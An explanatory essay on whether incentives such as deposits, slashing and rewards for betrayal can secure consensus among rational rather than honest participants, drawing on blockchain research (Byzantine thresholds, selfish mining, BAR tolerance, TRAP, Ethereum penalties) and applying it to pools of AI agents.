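# Can incentives secure a system of AI agents that are rational rather than honest?

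## What do honest, rational and Byzantine mean, and what is an AI agent pool?

A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets a group of computers keep identical copies of one record, even when some of the computers break down or their owners cheat. Engineers first wrote such protocols for jobs like keeping copies of a database, where one or a few organisations ran all the machines. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum use them to keep a public record of payments among strangers. Nobody can vet these participants, so the designers pay those who follow the rules and, in some systems, fine those who break them. AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They now raise a similar problem, because agents that belong to different people have begun to deal with one another, and their owners do not all want the same thing.

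### Three kinds of participant

Suppose four shopkeepers, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, settle their debts in a shared ledger. Each keeps a copy. They take turns proposing the next entry, which the others write down, and the ledger is useful only while the copies match. Ana has 100 coins. She could tell Ben that she is paying all 100 to him, tell Carla that she is paying them to her, and collect goods from both.

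An honest participant follows the protocol's rules whether or not it benefits from doing so, so an honest Ana sends everyone the same entry. A rational participant breaks the rules exactly when it expects to gain by it, so a rational Ana sends two conflicting entries if the extra goods are worth more to her than what she expects to lose. A Byzantine participant may do anything for any reason, including harming itself to damage the system. A Byzantine Ana might send conflicting entries at a loss because she wants the ledger to fail, or because her computer has a fault.

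*Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) draws the same distinctions and explains why designers like to assume rationality. A designer who does so can ignore people who would pay just to cause chaos, and only has to make cheating unprofitable. The Byzantine assumption is more cautious, because a participant who may do anything may also do whatever a rational cheat would do. A protocol that survives one Byzantine member in four therefore also survives one rational member in four, but the reverse does not follow.

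The terms draw on two research traditions. Azouvi and Hicks (2019) explain in *SoK* that security researchers study adversaries who want to break a system and seldom ask what success is worth to them, while game theorists study agents who put a value on each outcome and choose the best. In *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues combine both kinds of participant in one model with a third kind, who follow the protocol.

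### How many Byzantine members a group can survive

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the subject its name. In it, generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. The equivalent protocol for the ledger must ensure that all honest recipients write down the same entry and that, if the proposer is honest, it is the entry the proposer sent.

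Three shopkeepers cannot do this if one of them is Byzantine. Without Dev, Ben might receive "Ana pays Ben" from Ana while Carla reports that Ana told her "Ana pays Carla". Either Carla is lying or Ana sent two different entries, and Ben sees the same messages in both cases. Because Ana may be honest, the second condition requires him to write down what she told him. By the same reasoning, Carla has to write down what Ana told her. If Ana is the cheat, Ben and Carla are both honest but their copies differ.

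Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Ana sends her entry to Ben, Carla and Dev, each of them tells the other two what she sent, and each then writes down the version that the majority of the three reports support. If Ana is honest and Dev is Byzantine, Ben gets the true entry from Ana and Carla and a false one from Dev, so he writes down the true entry. Carla does the same, because she gets the true entry from Ana and Ben. If Ana is Byzantine and sends three different entries, Ben, Carla and Dev pass them on faithfully, so all three have the same three versions. When no version has a majority, they use a default, such as leaving the line blank. They therefore all write the same thing, although it may be useless.

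In general, a group of *n* can tolerate *f* Byzantine members only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so it needs at least four members to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three. The proof reduces every larger case to the case of three. If some protocol let 3*f* members cope with *f* traitors, three people could each simulate a third of those members. One traitor among the three would then control at most *f* of the simulated members, so the three could reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible.

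This bound applies when senders can make up the content of their messages. Lamport and colleagues also showed that unforgeable signatures remove it, since Carla cannot misreport an entry that Ana has signed. But their solution also needs members to notice when a message has failed to arrive, and on the internet a silent computer may be faulty or merely slow. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why the bound applies again in that setting, even with signatures. The group cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because *f* members may never answer. But the silent members may be honest and slow, in which case *f* of the replies that did arrive come from faulty members. The *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber those *f*, so *n* must exceed 3*f*. With four members, the group waits for three replies, of which at least two are honest. With three members,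 it can wait for only two, which may contradict each other.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Castro and Liskov say that keeping them independent under malicious attack takes some work, and suggest that each machine run different software and have its own administrator.

Bitcoin has a different threshold because it does not count members. In the design Nakamoto published in *Bitcoin* (2008), participants called miners bundle payments into blocks and race to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds a block to the chain. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old payment requires solving the puzzle again for its block and every later one. Everyone treats the longest chain, meaning the one that took the most computational work, as the true record.

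A miner who wants to take back a payment must therefore build a rival chain and overtake the honest one. Let *p* be the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* the probability that the attacker does. The attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. This chance shrinks exponentially as *z* grows if the attacker has less than half of the computing power, but an attacker with half or more eventually catches up however long the payee waits. Protection weakens well before the attacker reaches half. By Nakamoto's calculation, a payee who wants the risk of fraud below 0.1 per cent must wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10 per cent of the power, 24 against one with 30 per cent, and 340 against one with 45 per cent.

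Whether the limit is one half or one third depends largely on message delays. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) collects the known limits for protocols with signatures. If every message arrives within a known time, agreement is possible as long as Byzantine participants hold less than half of the resource that carries voting power. If delays can be long and unpredictable for a while, the limit drops to one third, and it holds only if the protocol can count on all its registered honest participants being active. With such delays, no protocol can guarantee agreement in a system like Bitcoin, whose members come and go unannounced, even if nobody is Byzantine.

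None of these thresholds depends on participants' motives. Bitcoin needs a majority of its computing power to follow the protocol, "whether because they are honest or simply rational", as Azouvi and Hicks put it. Four shopkeepers who follow the rules only for profit are as good as four honest ones while doing so is profitable. When it stops being profitable, all four may cheat at once, and a protocol that can survive only one cheat in four cannot protect against that.

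### Who may join, and what a vote costs

A permissioned system has a fixed list of known members, as the shopkeepers' ledger does. A permissionless system is open to anyone, without proof of identity. Its designer does not know in advance who will take part or how many will, and members can leave without notice or appear under several names. A rule based on the number of members, like 3*f* + 1, therefore cannot work there without changes.

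In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. If anyone could join the ledger, Dev could join under six more names and cast seven votes out of ten. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions too strict for any large system. Making each newcomer solve a puzzle gives partial protection. A party with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can still pass as ten members, and if the puzzles are not all set at the same time, it can solve them one after another and pass as any number.

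Proof of work, Bitcoin's method, makes voting power proportional to computing power rather than giving each person one vote. A miner who splits into ten names gains nothing, because the ten names share the same machines. Proof of stake, which Ethereum has used since 2022, makes voting power proportional to stake, a deposit that a participant locks up and can lose. According to the Ethereum project's guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a user deposits 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to become a validator, who checks new blocks and votes on them. A block becomes final only after validators with two thirds of all the stake have voted for it, so the one-third limit here applies to the share of stake.

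Slashing means taking away the stake of a participant shown to have broken the rules. The clearest offence is equivocation, which means signing two conflicting statements, such as two rival blocks for the same place in the chain, because the two signatures prove it. Another Ethereum guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, explains that the penalty rises with the amount of stake slashed at around the same time. A lone offender loses a small part of the deposit, while participants in a mass attack can lose all of it. In the ledger, Ana would put coins in a locked box before her turn to propose, and would lose them if Ben and Carla compared her signed slips and found that they differed. Whether that stops her depends partly on how the deposit compares with the 100 coins' worth of goods.

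Designers use a concept from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, to judge whether such payments and fines work. It is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Suppose each of the four shopkeepers earns one coin when their entry matches the majority's. If three write the truth, the fourth earns the coin only by writing it too, so it is an equilibrium for all four to write the truth. It is also an equilibrium for all four to write the same lie, because a shopkeeper who alone told the truth would earn nothing. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only from one participant changing strategy alone, so two shopkeepers who switch together may still both profit.

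Rules are incentive-compatible when following them is each participant's best choice. Ford and Böhme write that people usually argue for this by showing that the rules form a Nash equilibrium. Existing cryptocurrencies are often not incentive-compatible. The profitable attacks that Ford and Böhme list include selfish mining, in which a miner gains by temporarily keeping new blocks secret.

### Three kinds of agent pool

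An agent pool is a set of AI agents that share a task, a market or a resource. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, stresses that agents in such systems make their own decisions, may hold private information, and can pursue their own objectives or ones delegated by a person or another AI. He contrasts closed teams that work together on a set task with open systems whose members may have competing aims. For questions about incentives, it helps to divide open systems further by who can exclude an agent.

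The simplest pool is a pipeline with a single operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. A software company might have one agent divide up the work of repairing a security flaw, a second write the patch and a third test it. The company sets every agent's objective, and no outsider has a say in how the pool is run. Fining an agent would only move the company's own money around. The company cannot be sure that an agent pursues the objective it was given, but it can read the logs and remove or replace the agent at any time.

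When several users' agents share a resource, no single party controls all of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Each has access to its own user's preferences, and the two may bid against each other until one gives way in return for a payment. Each user sets their own assistant's objective. Whoever controls the bookings can refuse to deal with an assistant that misbehaves, but only its user can switch it off or change its instructions. Even if both assistants serve their users faithfully, they may have reason to misstate what the accommodation is worth to those users.

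Even the refusal is much less effective in an open market of agents from unknown operators. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes another scenario, in which one robot pays a second to do a nearby job, and the second buys information from a third agent on whether the price is fair. If anyone can enter agents in such a market without proof of identity, each operator sets objectives that the others cannot see. A trading partner can refuse to deal with a bad agent, but nobody can remove it permanently, because its operator can bring it back under a new name. Such a market is a permissionless setting, so it is open to Sybil attacks.

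Any of these pools can contain honest, rational and Byzantine agents. An agent may follow the rules because it was trained to, or only as long as doing so serves its objective. An agent that malfunctions or falls under an attacker's control is Byzantine, whatever its operator intended. The operator of a pipeline can test its agents before relying on them, but a stranger in an open market has little to go on except what the other agents stand to gain or lose. Nakamoto used this kind of reasoning when he argued that an attacker with most of the computing power ought to earn more by mining new coins than by undermining Bitcoin, in which he holds his own wealth.

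## Why do cryptocurrency protocols not rely on honesty, and what replaces it?

In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) proved that a large enough minority of Bitcoin miners can earn more than its share of the rewards by using a strategy called selfish mining. The usual view had been that a miner with 10 per cent of the computing power would earn about 10 per cent of the rewards and could not raise that share by cheating. Nakamoto had argued something similar about a miner with most of the power. If the usual view had been correct, Bitcoin could have done without honest miners.

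### How selfish mining works

A miner who follows Bitcoin's rules publishes each new block at once and builds on the longest chain, or on the one that arrived first if two are the same length. A selfish miner keeps new blocks secret so that the others waste effort on blocks that will not count. The selfish miner that Eyal and Sirer consider is a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards.

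Suppose the public chain has 100 blocks and the attacking pool finds block 101. It tells nobody and starts work on block 102.

If the honest miners find their own block 101 before the attacker finds block 102, the attacker immediately publishes its block 101, and the two chains tie. The attacker's members all build on the attacker's block. Honest miners build on whichever block reached them first, and γ is the share of them who build on the attacker's. If the attacker finds the next block, it gets the rewards for both of its blocks. If an honest miner finds it on top of the attacker's block, each side gets one reward. If an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, the attacker gets nothing.

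But the attacker may find block 102 while the others are still working on block 101. This gives it a safe lead of two blocks, so it keeps extending its secret chain and releases one block for each one the honest miners publish. Because it has less than half of the mining power, its lead will almost certainly shrink to one block eventually. It then publishes the rest of its chain, which is one block longer than the public one, so the honest miners switch to it and lose the rewards for all the blocks they built in the meantime. Whenever the attacker falls behind, it abandons its own chain and joins the public one.

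Both sides lose blocks in this way, but the honest miners lose more. If α is the attacker's share of the computing power, its share of the rewards is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

When γ is 0, every honest miner sides against the attacker in a tie. For an attacker with 40 per cent of the mining power, the numerator is then 0.1664 and the denominator 0.344, which gives it 48.4 per cent of the rewards. Of every 100 blocks found, about 34 of the attacker's 40 and about 36 of the honest miners' 60 end up in the final chain.

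Selfish mining beats honest mining when α is between (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) and one half. (An attacker with more than half can ignore everyone else's blocks.) The threshold is one third if γ is 0, one quarter if γ is one half, and zero if γ is 1. It depends on γ because the attacker risks losing a block only when it holds exactly one in secret and has to win a tie.

Eyal and Sirer thought an attacker could push γ close to 1 by adding many non-mining computers to the network. These would listen for a new honest block and pass on the attacker's rival block instead. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied chains, which fixes γ at one half. But no way of settling ties raises the threshold above one third, so a bare majority of honest miners does not make honest mining the best choice for everyone else.

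They also expected rational miners to keep joining the selfish pool until it had a majority and controlled the currency, because above the threshold every new member raises the earnings of the existing ones.

### Whether it pays in practice

At first, the attacker in the example earns less than it would by mining honestly, collecting 34 rewards in the time that honest mining would have brought it 40. The extra income comes only after Bitcoin makes its puzzles easier, which it does to keep the chain growing by one block every ten minutes on average. Once the chain is back to that pace, the attacker collects 48 of every 100 rewards.

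Whether Bitcoin rewards honesty therefore depends on what miners want and whether mining difficulty changes. In *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, Kiayias and Stouka (2020) attribute contradictory conclusions about Bitcoin to differences in such assumptions. They call a protocol a coalition-safe equilibrium if a group of participants under one coordinator cannot noticeably raise its joint payoff by breaking the rules, except with negligible probability. The payoffs are "virtual" because a reward is an entry in the shared record and has value only if other people's copies show it too. A protocol fails the test if cheating raises the group's payoff in even one outsider's copy.

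With fixed difficulty, Bitcoin passes this test when miners care about how many coins they earn, even if all participants but one collude. It fails if the difficulty adjusts, or if miners care about their share of all rewards. FruitChain, a later design that distributes rewards more evenly, passes even when miners care about their share, as long as fewer than half collude. The proof assumes that difficulty is fixed, messages arrive on time and the coalition's membership never changes, so it does not cover all the conditions of a live currency.

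Eyal and Sirer called the danger from their attack imminent. When they published it, some mining pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's mining power, and at times more than a third. Two months later, ScienceBlogs' *Is Bitcoin Currently Experiencing a Selfish Miner Attack?* (2014) examined the data and concluded "Probably not." This is weak evidence that the pools were honest, since a selfish pool can easily hide by publishing its blocks from different network and payment addresses.

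Miners have attacked some smaller currencies. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, mention a selfish-mining attack on Monacoin that cost an exchange 90,000 dollars. In 2025 the blockchain network Qubic ran a mining campaign against Monero, a privacy-focused currency, and advertised it as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks and the periods when it had probably withheld blocks. Qubic switched between the standard selfish-mining strategy and more cautious variants, and over the whole campaign it earned no more than it would have by mining honestly. It still disrupted Monero, so it may have had a goal other than mining rewards.

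The theory thus predicts miners' behaviour rather poorly, but it shows that a designer cannot count on self-interest alone to produce honest behaviour. The Monero case shows that someone may attack even if it earns them no more.

### Designing for participants who are all selfish

Computer scientists had faced a similar problem before Bitcoin existed. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup system whose users store copies of one another's files. It was designed for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. Each student would like to store files on the others' disks without giving up any space in return, so all 500 have the same reason to cheat.

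The BAR model, named after its Byzantine, altruistic (honest) and rational participants, sets two standards for a protocol. An incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant (IC-BFT) protocol keeps its guarantees despite Byzantine members, and following it exactly is the best choice for every rational member. A Byzantine altruistic rational tolerant (BART) protocol only has to keep its guarantees even if rational members deviate from it for their own benefit. In a shared file-storage system, for example, a student may take a shortcut that saves bandwidth as long as everyone can still recover their files. Every IC-BFT protocol is also a BART protocol, but the reverse is not true.

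Some cheating is easy to punish. If a student signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data with another signature, the two messages prove the offence. A student who never replies, or who claims that a request timed out, is harder to deal with because an outsider cannot tell who is at fault. Aiyer and colleagues respond to this in three ways. Members stop serving a partner who has gone silent. The protocol makes an excuse take as much effort as the proper answer, so members gain nothing by choosing the excuse. Members can also impose extra work, called penance, on anyone who answers late.

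With these measures, the system does not need any altruistic members. It tolerates up to (*n* − 2)/3 Byzantine members, which is 166 of the 500 students, and the other 334 can all be rational. The designers assume that these 334 benefit from the service in the long run, expect the worst from the Byzantine members, and follow the rules when cheating would gain them nothing extra. They also assume that rational members do not collude. Members who collude count as Byzantine, so the guarantee does not cover a conspiracy of 167 students, even if they only want free storage.

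The system also needs a trusted authority to control who joins. In the dormitory, the university does this with identity cards, but an open market of AI agents has no such authority.

Martin and Jung wanted to bring the BAR approach to blockchains, and they describe a "gatekeeping attack" that needs only selfish members. In a proof-of-stake system, a newcomer's deposit is a transaction that an existing member has to put into a block. If ten members with equal stakes take turns producing blocks, each earns a tenth of the rewards, which falls to an eleventh when a newcomer joins with the same stake. The ten therefore earn more by leaving the newcomer's deposit out.

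The remedy exempts requests to join from the block's size limit, so a member who includes one collects the fee without giving up another transaction. A member who ignores a request loses the reward for the block if *f* + 1 others report it. Since *f* is the largest number of Byzantine members that the protocol allows, at least one of those reports must come from a member who is not Byzantine. This works against a member who acts alone, but if all ten members agree to keep newcomers out, nobody will file a report. The model's assumptions exclude such an agreement.

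### Coalitions and (k,t)-robustness

Treating all colluders as Byzantine is cautious, but it ignores the fact that colluders who only want money will stop when collusion is no longer profitable. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines separate measures for tolerating coalitions and tolerating arbitrary behavior. A set of strategies is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* participants can change strategy together in a way that makes any of its members better off. A Nash equilibrium is the case where *k* is 1. A set of strategies is *t*-immune if up to *t* participants can do anything without making the others worse off.

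The shopkeepers' ledger shows why *k* matters. Each shopkeeper earns one coin for an entry that matches the majority's, so nobody gains by lying alone. But Ana could offer Ben and Carla a share of the goods she would get if they write down the same lie. Their three matching entries out of four would be a majority, so all three would still earn their coin and have the goods as well. Telling the truth is therefore 1-resilient but not 3-resilient.

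A (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium combines the two requirements. Let C be a coalition of at most *k* participants and T a separate group of at most *t* Byzantine ones, while everyone else follows the protocol. Write σ for the protocol's strategy, φ for any other plan the coalition might adopt, and τ for whatever the Byzantine group does. Then for every member *i* of C, the payoff *u* must satisfy

*u*ᵢ(C plays σ, T plays τ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(C plays φ, T plays τ)

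No member of the coalition can gain from any joint plan, whatever the Byzantine participants do. Immunity is the additional requirement that the Byzantine participants cannot hurt those who follow the rules.

The condition applies to each member separately, whereas Kiayias and Stouka add up the payoffs of the whole coalition. Abraham and colleagues chose the stricter version because one member may have hijacked the others' computers, or may be threatening or paying them. In those cases, one member's gain is enough to make the whole coalition deviate from the protocol.

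### Why cooperation needs an uncertain end

Threats of future punishment work only on participants who expect to interact again. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) shows how much this matters for a method of dividing a secret, such as the code of a safe, into *n* shares so that any *m* of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. The secret is one point on a curve, and each share is another. If *m* is 2, the curve is a straight line, so any two shares determine it, but a single share fits infinitely many lines.

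Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each hold one share of a secret and need all three shares to learn it. Each wants above all to learn the secret, and would also prefer that the others not learn it. They agree to announce their shares at the same moment, so Ana's choice cannot affect what the others announce. If Ben and Carla both announce, Ana learns the secret either way, but if she stays silent, she is the only one who learns it. If either of them stays silent, she cannot learn it whatever she does. Silence is therefore never worse for her and sometimes better. Ben and Carla can reason in the same way, so nobody announces a share.

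Spreading the exchange over several rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish silence in the last round, so nobody sends anything useful in it. Participants in the second-to-last round then have no later cooperation to lose, so they send nothing useful either, and the same argument works backwards to the first round. Halpern and Teague proved that this happens in every procedure with a commonly known limit on its length.

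Announcing a share can be a Nash equilibrium even when people have a reason to stay silent. If any three of four shares are enough to recover the secret, it is an equilibrium for all four people to announce theirs, because one person's silence would make no difference. Halpern and Teague therefore also required that strategies survive a process that repeatedly removes every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

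Their fix makes the protocol end after a random number of rounds. In a simple version, each of the three participants tosses a coin every round and sends their share only if it lands heads. Everyone then has to reveal their toss. If someone tossed heads but sent nothing, the others stop for good. If nobody cheated and the secret is still unknown, whoever issued the shares hands out new ones and the group tries again.

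If Ana tosses heads and keeps quiet, there is a one-in-four chance that Ben and Carla have both tossed heads too, in which case she alone learns the secret. If they have not, they catch her and nobody learns it. If the secret is worth 10 to her when only she knows it, 6 when everyone does, and 0 when nobody does, silence is worth 2.5 on average and cooperation is worth 6, so she cooperates. If sole knowledge were worth 30, silence would be worth 7.5 and she would cheat. The designer would then need coins that land heads less often. With heads one time in four, silence would be worth about 1.9.

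The simple version still has a flaw. If only Ben and Carla toss heads, Ana receives their shares and learns the secret alone without having cheated. In the full protocol, the players first work out whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing their individual tosses, and those with heads send their shares only if it is. Either one person sends a share, which is useless alone, or all three do. The protocol takes 5/*α*³ steps on average, where *α* is now the chance of heads. That is 40 steps with fair coins and 320 if heads come up one time in four. A greater temptation to cheat requires a lower chance of heads, which makes the protocol slower.

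The designer must know roughly how much the players value the secret, and messages must arrive on time. Later work relaxed these conditions. Abraham and colleagues extended the method to withstand coalitions of all players but one, and to work in groups of only two, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. If coalitions are smaller than a third of the group, the designer no longer needs to know the players' payoffs. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) removed the need for simultaneous announcements and adapted its protocol to networks with unpredictable delays. Kol and Naor noticed that earlier solutions based on cryptography still had a maximum length, so the backward argument could start from the last round, even though it was enormously far off. They designed protocols with no maximum length.

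Blockchains have the advantage that nobody announces a last block. *Betting on Blockchain Consensus with Fantômette* (Azouvi, McCorry and Meiklejohn, 2018) models a proof-of-stake protocol as a game that ends at a time the players do not know. It uses (*k*,*t*)-robustness as its standard because a proof that honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium does not cover Byzantine players. Fantômette also makes more behaviour punishable. In an ordinary blockchain, nobody can tell which rival blocks a participant had seen before choosing where to build. In Fantômette, each block lists the other recent blocks its creator knew of, so the protocol can take part of the deposit of someone who made the wrong choice. A participant who plans to leave still knows which round will be their last, and only something like a deposit can hold them to the rules in that round.

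### Paying a conspirator to betray the others

*TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) presents a protocol that lets a group with unpredictable message delays tolerate more than one-third cheaters if some of those cheaters only want money. The protocol offers a reward to conspirators who expose the conspiracy.

TRAP starts from an existing kind of consensus protocol in which members sign their messages. Conspirators can make honest members accept two different results only if at least a third of the group signs conflicting messages, which later serve as proofs of fraud. But the conspirators may have spent the stolen money by the time anyone compares the signatures. TRAP therefore treats the first result as provisional and adds a second stage before it becomes final. In this stage, a conspirator can hand over the proofs, keep their deposit and collect a reward. The other conspirators lose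 their deposits, which pay for the reward, and the honest members settle on a single result.

Imagine a group of seven with four honest members, two rational ones and one Byzantine one. An ordinary protocol for seven tolerates two cheats, and here there are three. Fraud would bring in 100 coins. The Byzantine member only wants to do damage and leaves the money to the two rational members, who would get 50 each. Every member has put down a deposit of 26 coins, and the reward is 52, the deposits of two conspirators. By TRAP's formulas, one betrayal is enough to stop the fraud. Each rational member faces these payoffs:

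| Own choice | Other rational member goes through with the fraud | Other rational member betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Go through with the fraud | 50 | −26 |
| Betray | 52 | 13 on average |

The 13 is each traitor's expected payoff from a random draw between the two, in which the winner gets 52 and the loser forfeits 26. Betrayal is better in both columns, so both rational members betray and the fraud fails.

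In the second stage, members first send their claims in encrypted form, then report which encrypted claims they have received, and only then release the keys. Anyone who waits to see whether others will betray is therefore too late to claim. If a rational member simply published the proofs instead, the Byzantine member could rush to claim the reward as well, and that threat might keep the rational member loyal. Rational members also cannot make money by staging a fake conspiracy among themselves, because the reward would come entirely out of their own deposits.

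With *k* rational and *t* Byzantine members, TRAP works if

*n* > max(3*k*/2 + 3*t*, 2(*k* + *t*))

In TRAP, a Byzantine member counts as much against the group's tolerance as in an ordinary protocol, but a rational one counts less. With 100 members, an ordinary protocol tolerates 33 cheats, while TRAP tolerates 20 Byzantine members together with 26 rational ones, or 49 rational ones with no Byzantine members. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's own example of seven members, one rational and two Byzantine, falls just short of the bound, which requires more than 7.5 members. They also prove that any protocol that exceeds the one-third limit in this setting must give enough conspirators a reason to betray the coalition. Otherwise the coalition can show one result to some honest members and another to the rest.

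The second part of the bound keeps the coalition below half of the members, so TRAP reduces how many honest members a group needs but still requires more than half to be honest rather than just rational. Its guarantee is also weaker than the one Abraham and colleagues defined, because it rules out only coalitions in which every rational member gains.

The deposits are also a difficulty, because the designer has to know the largest sum that a fraud could bring in, which may be the whole market value of a currency. Each member must deposit slightly more than that sum divided by ⌈*n*/3⌉ − 1 to cover every mix of members that the bound allows. In a large group, the deposits total about three times the sum. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge signatures, that communication and computing cost nothing, and that rational members have no reason to break the rules except the money from a disagreement.

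### How much honesty is left

Martin and Jung go furthest in rejecting reliance on honesty, wanting blockchains to work even if every participant who is not malicious is selfish. They argue that with so much money at stake, people will be tempted to run modified software, and designers should make as few assumptions as possible. A protocol that works without altruists also works with them, so they see no point in counting on any. Aiyer and colleagues had already argued that where everyone could gain by cheating, no assumed limit on the number of cheaters is believable.

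But some people do cooperate when it does not benefit them. Abraham and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks, where a selfish user would download files without sharing any. In studies of one such network, Gnutella, almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, and the top 1 per cent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses. The network depended on a small minority whose behaviour a model of selfish users would not predict. Bitcoin has also had such help. When a software bug split its chain in March 2013, the two largest mining pools repaired the split by manually abandoning one branch, although they may have done so partly to protect their own income.

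Eyal and Sirer accept that some miners act from a sense of fairness or community, and that selfish pools would stay below the threshold if there were enough such miners. They guess that these miners make up less than two thirds of the total, too few to rule out a selfish pool with a third of the mining power. A protocol therefore shouldn't rely on altruism alone, but altruism still helps, because every honest miner who refuses to join a selfish pool makes the attack harder to start.

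Incentives can also drive out existing good behaviour. Azouvi and Hicks recall an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a nursery began to fine parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they continued to do so after the nursery dropped the fine.

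## When does the threat of losing a deposit deter an attack?

If people treat a fine as a price, as the parents at the nursery did, the designer has to set it high enough that nobody wants to pay it. Proof-of-stake systems take the fine out of a deposit, so an offender cannot lose more than the deposit contains. The deposit required depends on how much cheating earns and how likely the cheat is to lose the deposit.

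### The basic condition

Suppose Ana can gain *g* by cheating, and the others catch her with probability *p*. If they do, she gets nothing from the fraud and loses her stake *S*. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS* to her. Honesty is worth 0, so it pays at least as well as cheating when

*S* ≥ *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If an attack would gain $100 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the deposit must be at least $900 to cancel the expected profit. In ten attempts, an attacker would succeed nine times on average and collect $900, so the one failure must cost $900.

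If Ana keeps the gain even when the others catch her, cheating is worth *g* − *pS*, so the stake must be at least *g*/*p*, or $1,000. This version usually fits payment fraud better, because Ana has left with the goods by the time Ben and Carla compare their signed slips, and taking her stake does not recover the goods.

| Chance of detection | Stake needed if a caught cheat loses the $100 | Stake needed if a caught cheat keeps it |
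|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $100 | $200 |
| 100% | $0 | $100 |

The two columns always differ by exactly the gain from the attack. This difference hardly matters when detection is rare, but it matters a lot when detection is certain. In that case, deterring a fraud that always fails requires no deposit, while deterring a thief who always keeps the gain requires a deposit at least as large as the gain.

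Better detection reduces the deposit needed. If the chance of detection falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the required deposit rises from $900 to $1,900. Here *p* is the chance that Ana loses her stake, which may be lower than the chance that somebody notices the fraud. If Ben and Carla have proof but cannot open the locked box, *p* is zero and no deposit is large enough to deter her.

### Why designers slash equivocation

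Equivocation suits this kind of punishment because a program can check the two signatures that prove it without knowing the validator's motives. Other offences leave no such proof. Kannan and Deb point out in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (2023) that a program cannot establish whether a validator is deliberately excluding someone's transactions from the record.

The standard argument for slashing is that it deters validators from looking for accomplices. A validator with a small share of the stake cannot spend the same coins twice without help. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes how, if there were no penalty, it could look for help by signing two conflicting blocks and seeing who followed. If enough others did, the attack would succeed, and if not, the validator would have lost nothing. With slashing, the first validator to try this risks its deposit,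 because it gives everyone evidence against itself before it knows whether anyone will join.

Kannan and Deb think the fall in a currency's value after a successful attack is a weak deterrent, though some designers have hoped it would make slashing unnecessary. The fall hurts every holder, including validators who refused to take part, but only the attackers profit. A validator who expects the attack to succeed anyway will lose from the fall whether or not it joins, so it may as well join and take the profit. Slashing takes deposits only from validators who signed twice. If *N* validators have each deposited *S* and an attack needs a third of them, the attackers together stand to lose at least *NS*/3.

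mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, give the formula by which Ethereum's main penalty grows with the size of an attack:

penalty = 3 × (validator's stake) × (stake slashed at around the same time) / (total stake)

If validators with a tenth of all the stake equivocate together, each loses 30 per cent of its deposit, and if they hold a third, each loses all of it. For a lone validator with 32 ETH out of the 24 million then at stake, the same formula gives 0.00013 ETH, which the software at the time rounded down to zero. An offender also pays an immediate penalty, which used to be 1 ETH. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, this has been about 0.0078 ETH since the Electra upgrade. The offender also has to leave, and loses about another 0.07 ETH for missed duties while it waits to withdraw the rest of its deposit.

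The first Ethereum validator to sign twice in the hope that others will join therefore risks far less than the textbook argument suggests. It loses a large sum only if many others do the same, and then the attack may succeed. The designers scaled the penalty this way because a lone offence is usually an accident. Benjamin Edgington's *Slashing* (eth2book.info) traces every known case but one to operators who ran the same validator on two machines at once. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators. This record is consistent with slashing deterring attacks, but also with nobody ever having been in a position to mount one.

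Someone also has to find the contradictory signatures. Ethereum pays the validator that puts the proof into a block but not the person who discovered it, since the validator could copy the discoverer's report and claim the reward. Edgington says enough volunteers search anyway, and that one is sufficient. So even in Ethereum, the threat of a fine depends on someone doing more than the incentives require.

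### When punishment can single out the attacker

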